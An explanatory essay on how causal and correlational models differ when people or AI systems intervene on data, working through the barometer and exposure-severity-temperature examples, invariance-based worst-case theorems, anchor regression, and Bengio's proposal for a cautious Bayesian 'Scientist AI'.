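# Causal and correlational models when people or AI systems change the data

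## What a causal model says that a correlational model does not

A correlational model describes which values of a set of variables occur together and how often. A causal model describes the processes that produce those values, so a user can work out from it what would happen if somebody interfered with one of those processes. The two models are equally useful for forecasting a system that everyone leaves alone, but not once people, or AI systems acting for them, change how the data arise. For example, when a bank changes its lending rule and applicants learn what the rule rewards, the old records no longer describe the people now applying.

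Researchers disagree about how much this should matter for a machine that learns from data. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argued in 2024 that such a machine should give causal hypotheses more weight from the start. Others hold that a predictor using every available variable does as well or better. Still others hold that any system that copes with such changes must already have learned the causal structure. The dispute depends on a few definitions, and the example of a barometer introduces most of them.

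### Seeing and doing

A falling barometer needle predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Low air pressure causes both the fall and the storm, and neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this standard philosophical example to distinguish observing a value from setting it.

To put invented numbers on the difference, suppose that the air pressure is low on 200 days out of 1,000. The barometer's needle falls on 180 of those days and mistakenly on 80 of the other 800. Storms come on 50% of the low-pressure days and 5% of the rest, whatever the needle does. There are 140 storms in all, so someone who has not looked at the barometer should put the chance of a storm at 14%. The needle falls on 260 days, and 94 of those bring a storm (90 with low pressure, 4 without), so someone who sees it fall should say 36%.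 If someone instead holds the needle down every day, there are still 140 storms, so the chance of a storm on a day with the needle down is 14%.

The joint distribution of pressure, needle and storm gives the probability of every combination of their values. A conditional distribution gives the probabilities of one variable among the cases where another has a stated value. For example, P(storm | needle down) = P(storm and needle down) / P(needle down) = 0.094 / 0.26, or about 0.36. A correlational model consists of the joint distribution or a conditional distribution derived from it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a separate notation for the case where somebody forces the needle down, P(storm | do(needle down)), which here equals 0.14. This is also the overall frequency of storms, which can be calculated from the joint distribution, but the joint distribution alone doesn't show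 that the two probabilities are equal.

An intervention on the barometer's needle must be able to affect the storm only through the needle. Setting the needle by the roll of a die would meet this requirement. If an experimenter instead checked the air pressure and set the needle to match, needle and storm would stay correlated although neither causes the other, so this would not count as an intervention. Lowering the needle by lowering the pressure itself would also fail, as the philosopher James Woodward points out in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (2007), because it would change the weather too. A natural event with the right causal features also qualifies as an intervention, even if no human is involved.

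Many questions need no causal model. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) gives the example of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease early from brain scans, which requires only the conditional distribution of disease given scan. Choosing a brain stimulation that would slow the disease does require a causal model, because the stimulation changes the brain activity that the scans recorded.

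### Mechanisms, graphs and interventions

A mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. It can be written as a conditional distribution, such as P(needle | pressure), or as an equation with a noise term. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause, or parent, to its effect, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. For the barometer, the graph is needle ← pressure → storm. A structural causal model consists of a distribution for the noise terms and one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its parents and its own noise term.

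When the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

For the barometer this is P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). A hard intervention, do(X = x), forces a variable to a fixed value. We calculate its effects by deleting the forced variable's mechanism and substituting x for that variable in the other mechanisms, which are otherwise unchanged. Any combination of values that conflicts with x gets probability zero. This rule is called the truncated factorisation, and Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl describe it in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* as the standard way to define a causal model of this type. Forcing the needle down deletes P(needle | pressure) and leaves P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure). Summing over the two states of the pressure gives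 a storm probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, the same figure we got above by counting days.

Observing a variable and setting it can also lead to different predictions even when the variable is a cause. Weichwald and Peters give the example Z₂ = N₂, Z₁ = Z₂ + N₁ and Z₃ = Z₁ + 5Z₂ + N₃, where the noise terms N are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Forcing Z₁ up by one unit raises the expected value of Z₃ by one unit. When Z₁ is instead observed to be one unit higher, the expected value of Z₃ is 3.5 units higher, because a higher Z₁ is also a sign of a higher Z₂, which has a strong direct effect on Z₃. Someone who used the 3.5 from past data to predict the effect of forcing Z₁ up would greatly overestimate it.

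A soft intervention replaces the mechanism that determines a variable without fixing its value. Fitting the barometer with a stiffer spring, so that the needle falls on 70% of low-pressure days instead of 90%, is a soft intervention on the needle. Shifting every value of a variable by a constant and adding noise are also soft interventions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that some soft interventions make sense only for someone who already knows the graph. For example, one cannot make Y depend on X if Y is already a cause of X, because the arrows would form a cycle.

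All of this assumes that the mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that we can disrupt any one of them without disturbing the others. The assumption is safe for the needle and the storm, but it is a claim about the world, so algebra cannot guarantee it.

An intervention is an operation on a model, whereas an action is something that somebody does in the world. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate the gap between the two with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar does something that fixes B at 5, and A changes as well. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A too. She accepts that he has intervened only on B when A does not change, and she then counts that result as support for her model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under a rule like hers, every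 causal model that fits the undisturbed data passes every experiment. A causal model can therefore be tested only if its user decides which actions count as which interventions on grounds other than the outcome.

### Which changes in the data are interventions

A regime (called a domain or environment in many papers) is a setting in which the data follow one fixed distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. An interventional shift is a distribution shift that comes from a change in one or a few mechanisms while the rest stay the same.

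*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that predicts which customers are about to leave. Customers' age and background influence how actively they use the service. If average activity changes, one explanation is that more young people have signed up, while people of any given age behave as before. In that case, the mechanism of a variable without parents, P(demographics), has changed, and this changes average activity even though P(activity | demographics) is stable. If activity has changed but the mix of customers has not, P(activity | demographics) must have changed. A monitoring system that tracks only activity would raise the same alarm in both cases, though the right response to each may differ.

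Calling a shift interventional constrains the resulting distribution only if few mechanisms change. Richens and Everitt observe that mixing interventions on all the variables can produce any joint distribution over them. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is the conjecture that real changes usually alter only a few mechanisms. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which applies causal models to social surveys, assumes this by making it improbable that any given mechanism differs in a new setting.

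Biased sampling produces another kind of shift. If a weather station files a record only on days when the needle falls or a storm arrives, every filed day on which the needle stayed up had a storm. In the files, a falling needle therefore seems to lower the chance of a storm from 100% to 36%, although nobody has changed the pressure, the needle or the weather. The distortion comes from an additional variable, whether the station kept the record. This variable depends on both the needle and the storm, and it has the same value in every filed record. The customer company can have the same problem. Its model for ranking promotions learns only from customers the retention team decided to contact, so a new contact policy changes the sample even if no customer behaves differently.

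*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) presents a test for hidden selection. When a hidden selection rule changes, the apparent mechanisms of all the variables upstream of it change together. Genuine mechanism changes should be few and independent, so apparent changes in many upstream mechanisms at once are a sign of selection. The test depends on that assumption and requires the causal graph as an input.

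Richens and Everitt name one more exception, a change in the set of variables. If the station acquires a satellite feed, or the company launches a product that did not exist when it collected its data, the old model has no mechanism to alter to represent the change.

### What undisturbed data leave open

Suppose three variables form a chain, A → B → C. Their joint distribution is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B), which equals P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B) by the definition of conditional probability. By the same definition, this also equals P(C) × P(B | C) × P(A | B), the factorisation for the reversed chain, C → B → A. The two chains can therefore generate exactly the same joint distributions, and so can the fork A ← B → C.

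Intervening to set B to a new value distinguishes the three structures. In the first chain (A → B → C), C changes and A does not. In the reversed chain (C → B → A), A changes and C does not. In the fork (A ← B → C), both change.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. The three graphs above are equivalent because in each one, A and C are dependent but become independent once B is known. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) gives a simple test for equivalence, taken from a 1990 theorem by Verma and Pearl. Two graphs are equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same places where arrows from two unconnected variables point to a third. In the graph A → B ← C, the unconnected variables A and C both point to B, so this graph is not equivalent to the other three. Here A and C are independent but become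 dependent once B is known, and this pattern shows up even in data collected without intervening.

Knowing the order of events in time can settle the directions of arrows that the data alone leave open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that assumptions about the form of the equations can also settle them. If the equations are linear and the noise is normally distributed, undisturbed data identify only the equivalence class, but if the noise is not normal, the data can in principle identify the whole graph, even for two variables. These results help only as far as one can trust the assumed form.

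### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A learner that has to choose among hypotheses can do so by Bayes' rule:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives hypothesis h before seeing the data D. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of those data if h is true, and P(h | D) is the posterior, the probability of h once the data are in. To compare two hypotheses one divides one posterior by the other, and P(D) cancels:

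P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

Let h₁ be a fully specified chain A → B → C, and let h₂ be the reversed chain, C → B → A, with probabilities chosen to give the same joint distribution. Both models give any undisturbed data set the same likelihood, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however much of this data we collect. Deleu, whose doctoral thesis Bengio supervised, warns that arbitrarily picking one of several models that such data can't distinguish could lead to unsafe decisions, and proposes keeping a probability distribution over all of them.

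One common prior favours short hypotheses. It makes P(h) proportional to 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the description length of h, the number of bits needed to write h down in some fixed language. The factor 2^(−L(h)) is the probability that L(h) tosses of a fair coin produce a given string of L(h) bits. Each further bit halves the prior. A hypothesis that is ten bits longer than its rival starts 1,024 times less probable, and it becomes equally probable only when the data are 1,024 times more probable under it than under the rival.

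This prior may not help us choose between a chain and its reverse. If the three variables are yes-or-no, each chain needs five probabilities (one for the first variable and two for each of the others), so the two descriptions are equally long when the probabilities are written to the same number of decimal places. Bengio's argument is about whether a hypothesis h should have a higher prior probability, P(h), because it is causal.

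### One cause, one target, one effect

A model with three variables is enough to show why prediction and causation pull apart. It has a cause C with mean 0 and variance 1, a target Y that one wants to predict, and an effect E:

Y = C + e

E = Y + h

The noise terms e and h are independent of C and of each other, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. From here on, C stands for the cause and h for noise. For example, C could be exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the illness and E the patient's temperature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses these equations with an adjustable noise level, which is fixed at 1 here.

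The causal predictor uses only the direct causes of the target and forecasts C. Its error is Y − C = e, so its mean squared error is the variance of e, which is 1.

The all-variable predictor also uses E. An input of this kind, an effect of the thing one wants to predict, is an anti-causal feature. To find the best weights, write the forecast as aC + bE. Since E = C + e + h, the miss is

Y − aC − bE = (1 − a − b)C + (1 − b)e − bh

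The three terms are independent and each source has variance 1, so the mean squared error is (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b². Choosing a = 1 − b removes the first term. The other two are smallest at b = 1/2, where they sum to 1/2. The best forecast is therefore (C + E)/2, and its mean squared error is half that of the causal predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues' general formula gives the same weights at this noise level.

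| Inputs | Best linear forecast of Y | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 |
| C | C | 1 |
| E | 2E/3 | 2/3 |
| C and E | (C + E)/2 | 1/2 |

E helps predict Y because it depends on e, the part of Y that cannot be predicted from C. Subtracting C from E leaves e + h, a noisy measurement of e. Half of that difference is the best linear estimate of e, and adding it to C gives (C + E)/2. Even alone, the effect predicts Y better than the cause does. Weichwald and Peters give a more extreme version in which the effect is 10Y plus noise. The error is then 1/101 with both inputs, compared with 1 for the cause alone, but intervening on the effect would still not change Y.

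In the model with equal noise, observing E and setting it also lead to different predictions for Y. If we observe E = 3 and don't know C, the expected value of Y is 2. If we instead set E to 3, written do(E = 3), we replace the equation for E and leave the other two unchanged. The expected value of Y is then 0, because changing E does not affect Y.

The joint distribution does not determine any of this. If the variables are normally distributed, a reversed model reproduces the distribution exactly. In that model, E has variance 3, Y is 2E/3 plus noise of variance 2/3, and C is Y/2 plus noise of variance 1/2. Every entry in the table stays the same, including the weights of one half. But E is now the cause of Y, so do(E = 3) raises the expected value of Y to 2, and the causal predictor is the one that uses E.

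## The case for giving causal hypotheses more prior weight

### Bengio's argument

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) starts from the risk that an AI system might be confidently wrong about whether an action would cause serious harm. The usual training methods adjust a neural network until it fits the data, which in effect selects one explanation even when many others fit just as well. Several causal models can fit data collected without intervention, so training may select the wrong one, and the system will then misjudge what an action would do.

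His remedy is to keep every explanation that remains plausible. The hypotheses are computer programs of any length, with a description-length prior that favours shorter ones. After updating on the data, the system refuses an action if any sufficiently probable hypothesis predicts major harm. It will therefore refuse any action that the correct hypothesis predicts would cause major harm, as long as that hypothesis is sufficiently probable.

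The model of exposure (C), severity (Y) and temperature (E) shows why this caution is useful. A network that had converged on C → Y → E would predict that raising a patient's temperature does not worsen the illness. A system that assigned equal probability to the reversed model, E → Y → C, would have to treat raising the temperature as possibly harmful until someone ran an experiment.

Bengio concludes that causal explanations should have more weight in P(H) because one causal model can make predictions for a vast number of distributions, including many that never occurred in the training data. When people, animals or AI systems act, they intervene. A causal model covers interventions on any subset of its variables, and each intervention produces a new distribution, as Bengio puts it, "without changing any of the parameters in the model". The barometer model has five parameters: one probability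 for the pressure, two for the needle and two for the storm. We used three of them, unchanged, to work out the chance of a storm when somebody holds the needle down.

Favouring causal models over correlational ones is a separate proposal from keeping several causal models. The extra weight matters when a causal hypothesis and a correlational one have the same joint distribution, because undisturbed data cannot then change the odds between them. It does not help a learner choose between C → Y → E and its reversal, since both are causal.

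Strictly, a correlational model makes no predictions about interventions, so it cannot be wrong about them. It becomes a rival to the causal hypothesis when someone keeps using it after an intervention. They are then assuming, for example, that P(storm | needle down) stays at 36% no matter who or what moves the needle. The causal hypothesis would remain usable when agents act, but whether that is also a reason to think it true is a separate question. Bengio does not say how much extra weight causal hypotheses should get.

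### From autonomous relations to independent mechanisms

The idea that a variable keeps the same relation to its direct causes across different settings comes from economics. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, credits Trygve Haavelmo with recognizing this as early as 1943. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. His example was a car on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure an accurate relation between throttle pressure and top speed, and this is good enough for driving. But the relation may break down if some part of the car changes, while the laws that govern the parts still hold.

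Pearl made autonomy part of the definition of a causal model by treating an intervention as replacing one equation and leaving the others unchanged. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) note in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that this principle is now called invariance, autonomy or modularity.

In 2012 the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf and his colleagues applied a related principle to learning. They assumed that the mechanism linking cause to effect is independent of how the cause is distributed. The intuition, according to *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015), is that a mechanism is a property of the physical world, so it should not depend on what we feed into it. The distribution of a cause given its effect usually does change when the distribution of the cause changes. In the C, Y,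 E model, the best forecast of Y from C is C, whatever the variance of C. The best forecast of C from Y is Y/2 when C has variance 1, but 4Y/5 when C has variance 4.

Schölkopf, Bengio and colleagues proposed the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021), and the 2024 post continues that line of work. The barometer with a stiffer spring shows why sparse shifts would help a learner. The new spring changes only one of the causal model's five probabilities, since the needle now falls on 70% of low-pressure days instead of 90%. But it changes both probabilities in P(storm | needle), with the chance of a storm going from 36% to 34% when the needle falls and from 6.2% to 8.5% when it stays up. A learner with the causal model can re-estimate the one changed number from data on pressure and needle alone, while a learner with only P(storm | needle) needs to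 observe more storms.

### The worst-case theorem

Statisticians have turned the idea into a theorem about prediction. A predictor's worst-case error is the largest expected error it makes over a stated set of regimes. If the set includes every intervention on variables other than the target, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the one that uses only the target's direct causes, a result Christiansen and colleagues describe as well known.

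Suppose that a hospital's thermometers break and return random readings, so that independent noise of variance 3 replaces E. The variance of E was 3 before, so the readings look normal on their own. The all-variable predictor still forecasts (C + E)/2, and its miss is now

Y − (C + E)/2 = C/2 + e − E/2

The all-variable predictor's mean squared error is now 1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2. This is four times the old error of 1/2, and no better than forecasting 0 for every patient. The causal predictor does not use the thermometer readings, so its error stays at 1. If the random readings had variance v instead of 3, the all-variable predictor's error would be (5 + v)/4, which grows without limit as v increases.

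Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use the same device to prove the general result. They call a set of inputs invariant if the target has the same conditional distribution given those inputs in every regime. Their predictor outputs the expected value of the target given an invariant set. To show that no other predictor can have a smaller worst-case error, they construct from any regime a second one in which the invariant inputs and the target keep their joint distribution, but all the other inputs become independent noise.

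For each value of that noise, the competitor's forecast is a function of the invariant inputs. No function of those inputs has a smaller mean squared error than the target's expected value given those inputs, so the competitor does no better than the invariant predictor in the second regime. The invariant predictor's error is the same in both regimes because its forecast does not use the noise. So for every regime that is bad for the invariant predictor, there is another that is at least as bad for the competitor. This result applies to causal models because the target's direct causes form an invariant set as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself.

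This proof shows that no predictor does better than the causal one, but it doesn't rule out that another does equally well. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) rules this out for interventions that can force the inputs to any values. If another predictor differs from the causal mechanism at some combination of inputs, an adversary can force the inputs to that combination. That predictor's error is then the variance of the target's noise plus the square of the difference, while the causal predictor's error is the noise variance alone.

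Which model has the smallest worst-case error depends largely on the set of regimes considered. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) points out that ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear forecast, has the smallest worst-case error when the training distribution is the only regime in the set. The true causal coefficients do when the set contains all hard interventions on the inputs.

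The causal predictor can have the lower error on average, as well as in extreme cases. Let E = gY + h, where the factor g varies between regimes and equals 1 in training. The all-variable predictor forecasts (C + E)/2 as before. If g averages 1 in later regimes, with variance s², this predictor's average error is (1 + s²)/2, so the causal predictor is more accurate on average only when s² is above 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a related result for a predictor trained on pooled data from several regimes. When g averages zero, the causal predictor does at least as well on average however little g varies, and when g averages any other value, it does better once g varies enough.

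### What the theorem requires

The guarantee covers changes to C and E, but not changes to how Y arises. The table compares the two predictors after several kinds of change, without retraining.

| What changes | Error of the causal predictor, C | Error of the all-variable predictor, (C + E)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| C has variance 4 instead of 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| independent noise of variance 3 replaces E | 1 | 2 |
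| Y = C/2 + e replaces Y = C + e | 1.25 | 0.56 |

In the last row, a new treatment might have halved the effect of exposure on severity. The causal predictor still uses the old mechanism, so its error rises. The all-variable predictor's error rises only slightly, because a patient's temperature still reflects how ill the patient is. Bühlmann excludes such cases by requiring that a change neither act directly on the target nor alter the mechanism that links the inputs to the target.

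The table also shows that the direct causes are not always the best invariant set. If nobody interferes with E, C and E together are an invariant set, and the predictor that uses both has half the error. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives conditions under which an invariant set called the stable blanket, which may differ from the direct causes, has the smallest worst-case error.

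A hidden common cause creates a different problem. Suppose that age, U, raises both exposure and severity, but the hospital has no record of it:

C = U + n

Y = C + U + e

Here U, n and e are independent, each with variance 1. Fitting a line to undisturbed data gives the forecast 1.5C, because a high C is also a sign of a high U. If somebody then assigns exposure at random with variance v, this forecast has an error of 2 + v/4. The forecast C, which uses the true causal coefficient, has an error of 2 whatever v is. On the undisturbed data, however, its error is still 2, while the fitted line's is 1.5. Christiansen and colleagues extend the worst-case theorem to cases with hidden variables like this one, where the true causal function is still optimal but ordinary regression does not find it. One established way to recover it is to use an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation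 that affects the target only through the inputs and is unrelated to the hidden cause.

An unrecorded direct cause of Y does less damage to a causal predictor if it is independent of the recorded inputs, because it then counts as part of the noise in Y. But if somebody changes that cause, the noise changes too, and the predictor's error is no longer constant.

Knowing every arrow in the causal graph is not enough to predict outcomes if an intervention pushes the inputs beyond the range of the training data. A hospital that has seen only low exposures has no direct evidence about severity at high ones. Christiansen and colleagues show that predicting beyond the observed range requires strong assumptions about the shape of the causal function. Their method assumes that the function continues in a straight line.

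All of this depends on the invariance holding in unseen regimes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that this is a strong assumption and that no test on the training data can confirm it. They also doubt that anyone could prove a useful guarantee about unseen regimes without a similar assumption.

### Finding direct causes from several regimes

The theorem assumes the direct causes are known. When the data come from more than one regime, a learner can search for them by testing which relations stay fixed. Bühlmann describes one such method, invariant causal prediction, which he developed with Jonas Peters and Nicolai Meinshausen. It tests every set of inputs and keeps those for which the target's conditional distribution appears the same in every regime. It reports only the variables found in all the remaining sets. If the tests have a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that every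 reported variable is a direct cause.

The method is conservative, as the hospital example shows. Suppose we have data from before and after the thermometers broke. With enough data, the tests reject E alone and the pair of C and E. They keep both C alone and the empty set, because the overall distribution of severity has not changed. These two sets have no variable in common, so the method reports nothing. If we add a third regime with more varied exposure, the overall distribution of severity changes, so the tests reject the empty set and the method reports C.

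Evidence from several regimes can thus provide some of the support for causal hypotheses that Bengio gets from the prior. The data from all three hospital regimes are more likely if P(Y | C) stays fixed than if P(Y | E) does. The prior matters most when all the data come from a single regime.

### Sampling causal graphs

A prior over causal models helps little unless a learner can find the probable ones, and there are far too many to list. The number of possible causal graphs grows from 25 with three variables to about 10⁷² with twenty. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose training neural networks to generate each causal model with roughly its posterior probability. One method they suggest is the generative flow network, which Deleu applies to causal graphs.

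Such a network starts from a graph with no arrows, adds one arrow at a time without completing a cycle, and may stop at any point. We can picture water flowing out from the empty graph, with some of it stopping at each graph along the way. Training adjusts the flows so that the water entering a graph equals the water that moves on plus the water that stops there, and the amount that stops is proportional to the graph's prior times its likelihood. If we then follow the water, choosing each branch in proportion to its flow, our probability of stopping at a graph equals its posterior probability.

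Deleu compared the results with exact posteriors on small graphs, where a computer can still calculate them, then tested the method on simulated data with 20 variables and on measurements of protein signalling. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far applied these methods only to specialised theories with short descriptions, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems, so it is not yet known how well the methods scale.

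The most dangerous failure would be to miss a plausible hypothesis. If a network gives a good hypothesis almost no probability, it will almost never generate that hypothesis, so checking its samples will not reveal the omission. In the 2024 post, Bengio proposes to reduce this risk by having the system consider every theory in the human scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that people have also missed.

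He expects the description-length prior to favour human theories in any case, because a program could specify a published theory by citing its encyclopaedia entry but would have to spell out a new one in full. The same reasoning shows how much such a prior depends on the language used to measure length, since different hypotheses would be short in a language with different ready-made concepts.

### Causal programs and shared mechanisms

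In 2025 Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop this approach. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal version. Its variables are true-or-false statements, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A hypothesis is a program that takes any of these variables and returns that variable's mechanism, a function of the variable's direct causes and random noise.

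Every hypothesis in the 2026 framework is therefore a causal model, so causal explanations get all the prior weight. The 2024 post argued only for giving them more weight than other explanations. The definition of the prior requires only that every causal program has some positive probability and that the noise variables are independent. The intended prior exponentially favours shorter programs, but the definition allows other priors.

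Each variable about the future must also have exactly the same mechanism as some variable about the past. Suppose a hypothesis says that low pressure brings a storm on 50% of days until tonight and on 5% of days afterwards. It fits every weather record as well as the ordinary hypothesis does. A description-length prior would only make it less probable, by a factor of about a million if stating the switch took 20 extra bits. Sharing mechanisms is meant to exclude it, by making tomorrow's storms depend on pressure in the same way as past storms did. The formal statement requires only that some past variable have the same mechanism, but an accompanying remark explains that the two variables are meant to describe analogous events.

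This requirement lets us use old data to make predictions about a world that agents have since changed. Agents' actions may create new combinations of circumstances, but the laws that turn circumstances into outcomes stay the same. Bengio and colleagues present the requirement as a formal statement of the assumption that causal laws do not vary over time. That assumption is more likely to hold for air pressure than for human behaviour, since people may change how they respond once they learn of a new policy. The system's own published predictions can also change the future, and the framework treats them as interventions.

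The 2026 paper also gives a reason to expect causal hypotheses to do well once the data are in, apart from any advantage in the prior. Most of the training data would be records of what people have said or written. If a compound is toxic, that fact can help explain laboratory reports, news stories and warnings in many languages. A model without it has to account for each text separately. Models that include such underlying facts should therefore dominate the posterior, though the paper labels this an assumption and proposes ways to test it.

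They do prove several results about the trained predictor, including that, with enough training, it will rarely be confident where the exact posterior is not. The proof assumes that training converges to the exact posterior on the questions users will ask.

Another theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with a safety filter in place. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training. The second is the most by which training can multiply that share. The paper assumes that the second number is finite and argues informally that the product is small, but acknowledges that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

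None of these theorems shows that causal hypotheses deserve more prior weight, because the framework contains only causal hypotheses. It assumes that at least one program in the set is correct and that the data will eventually reveal as much about the causal structure as the observable facts could. If those facts include no interventions, the second assumption can hold while a causal chain and its reversal remain equally probable.

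The paper reports no experiments. It states what converting raw text into suitable statements must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It also leaves the efficient approximation of the posterior to future work, although the whole proposal depends on it.

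## The case for using every variable that predicts

The worst-case theorem favours the causal predictor if the data include every direct cause of the target, the target's own mechanism stays the same, and the other variables can change by any amount. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, accept the theorem but doubt that real data often meet its conditions. They compared the two kinds of predictor on 16 tasks, mostly using records about people, and found no task on which the causal predictor did better. If the conditions usually fail, a learner that ignores E predicts less accurately for patients in order to guard against a change that may never happen.

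### Small shifts do little harm

Suppose that an intervention adds d to E, for example because a hospital's new thermometers all read d too high. The all-variable predictor still forecasts (C + E)/2, and its miss is

Y − (C + E)/2 = (e − h − d)/2

Its mean squared error is therefore 1/2 + d²/4, while the causal predictor's error stays at 1. The all-variable predictor does worse only when d exceeds √2, about 1.41. Patients' temperatures in this model have a standard deviation of √3, about 1.73, so every thermometer would have to be off by more than 80% of a standard deviation. The broken thermometers in the previous section increased the error as much as an offset of about 2.4 would.

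Other changes don't harm the all-variable predictor. Nastl and Hardt observe that if regimes are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier for one is also the best for the others. This holds when the regimes differ only in how often each combination of inputs occurs. For each combination, the best classifier picks the more probable label, and that choice doesn't depend on how common the combination is. Nastl and Hardt conclude that a learner should approximate the best predictor on all the available variables as closely as possible.

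This kind of change can make the causal predictor less accurate. Suppose the noise is normal and a clinic starts to admit only patients whose temperature is 2 higher than expected from their exposure, so that E − C = 2. Their severity averages C + 1, which is what the all-variable predictor forecasts, so its error is still 1/2. The causal predictor forecasts C, and its error rises to 1.5. But the reweighting argument doesn't apply to the faulty thermometers, because there a given temperature now indicates a milder illness than before.

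Larger shifts affect worst-case performance more than typical performance. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) reports simulations in which the worst-case error of a non-causal regression rose rapidly as random interventions grew stronger, but its median performance changed little. According to the paper, non-causal methods can be close to optimal where only mild shifts are likely.

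### A mixture of the two predictors

A learner doesn't have to choose between the two predictors. It can forecast C + w(E − C), where w is the weight on the effect. Setting w = 0 gives the causal predictor and w = 1/2 gives the all-variable predictor. The miss is (1 − w)e − w(h + d), so the mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + d²)

If we know only that d² is at most D, the worst case is d² = D. The worst-case error is smallest at w = 1/(2 + D), where it equals (1 + D)/(2 + D).

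| Largest d² (D) | Best weight w | Worst-case error of the mixture | Of the all-variable predictor | Of the causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 1/102 | 0.99 | 25.50 | 1 |

At D = 2, the two original predictors each have an error of 1, and the mixture has an error of 3/4. The causal predictor is the best choice only in the limit as D goes to infinity. The learner also doesn't need to know D precisely, because a mixture tuned to D has a smaller error than the causal predictor as long as d² is less than 2D + 2.

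Finding such a mixture from real data is harder because the equations are unknown. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method that uses an anchor, a recorded variable that influences the others without being influenced by them. For example, the anchor could be the hospital that treated each patient. The method splits the forecast error into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, then minimises the mean square of the remainder plus γ times the mean square of the first part. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises forecasts more heavily if they are systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others.

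Suppose that thermometer offsets differ between the hospitals in the training data, with variance a². The part of the mixture's miss that depends on the hospital is −w times the offset, so anchor regression minimises

(1 − w)² + w² + γw²a²

This is the worst-case error we had before, with D = γa². If a² is 1/2, choosing γ = 4 protects against shifts up to D = 2 and gives a weight of 1/4. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, the penalised training error equals the worst-case error over all shifts up to a size set by γ in the directions in which the anchor moved the data. As γ grows, the estimated coefficients approach the instrumental-variable estimates, which give the causal coefficients if the anchor qualifies as an instrumental variable.

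One of their examples has a hidden common cause H, an anchor A that is either 1 or −1, and the equations X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, least squares gives about 1.67, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives about 1.29. When an intervention shifts X by 1.8, the mean squared errors are 5 for the causal coefficient, 4.66 for least squares and 4.28 for anchor regression. So even someone who knew the causal coefficient would predict better here by using either of the other two.

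The protection covers only directions in which the training data already vary. Suppose the hospitals differ in their thermometers but not in their patients' exposure, and exposure shifts later. If exposure and severity may have hidden common causes, the training data don't determine how much of the association between them is causal. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out the lowest worst-case error that any linear predictor can achieve in this case, given a known limit on the size of the causal coefficients. That error grows in proportion to the squared size of the new shift. If the shift is large enough, the best predictor gives exposure no weight, even though exposure is a cause of severity. Anchor regression and least squares generally keep some weight on exposure, so their worst-case errors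 grow faster.

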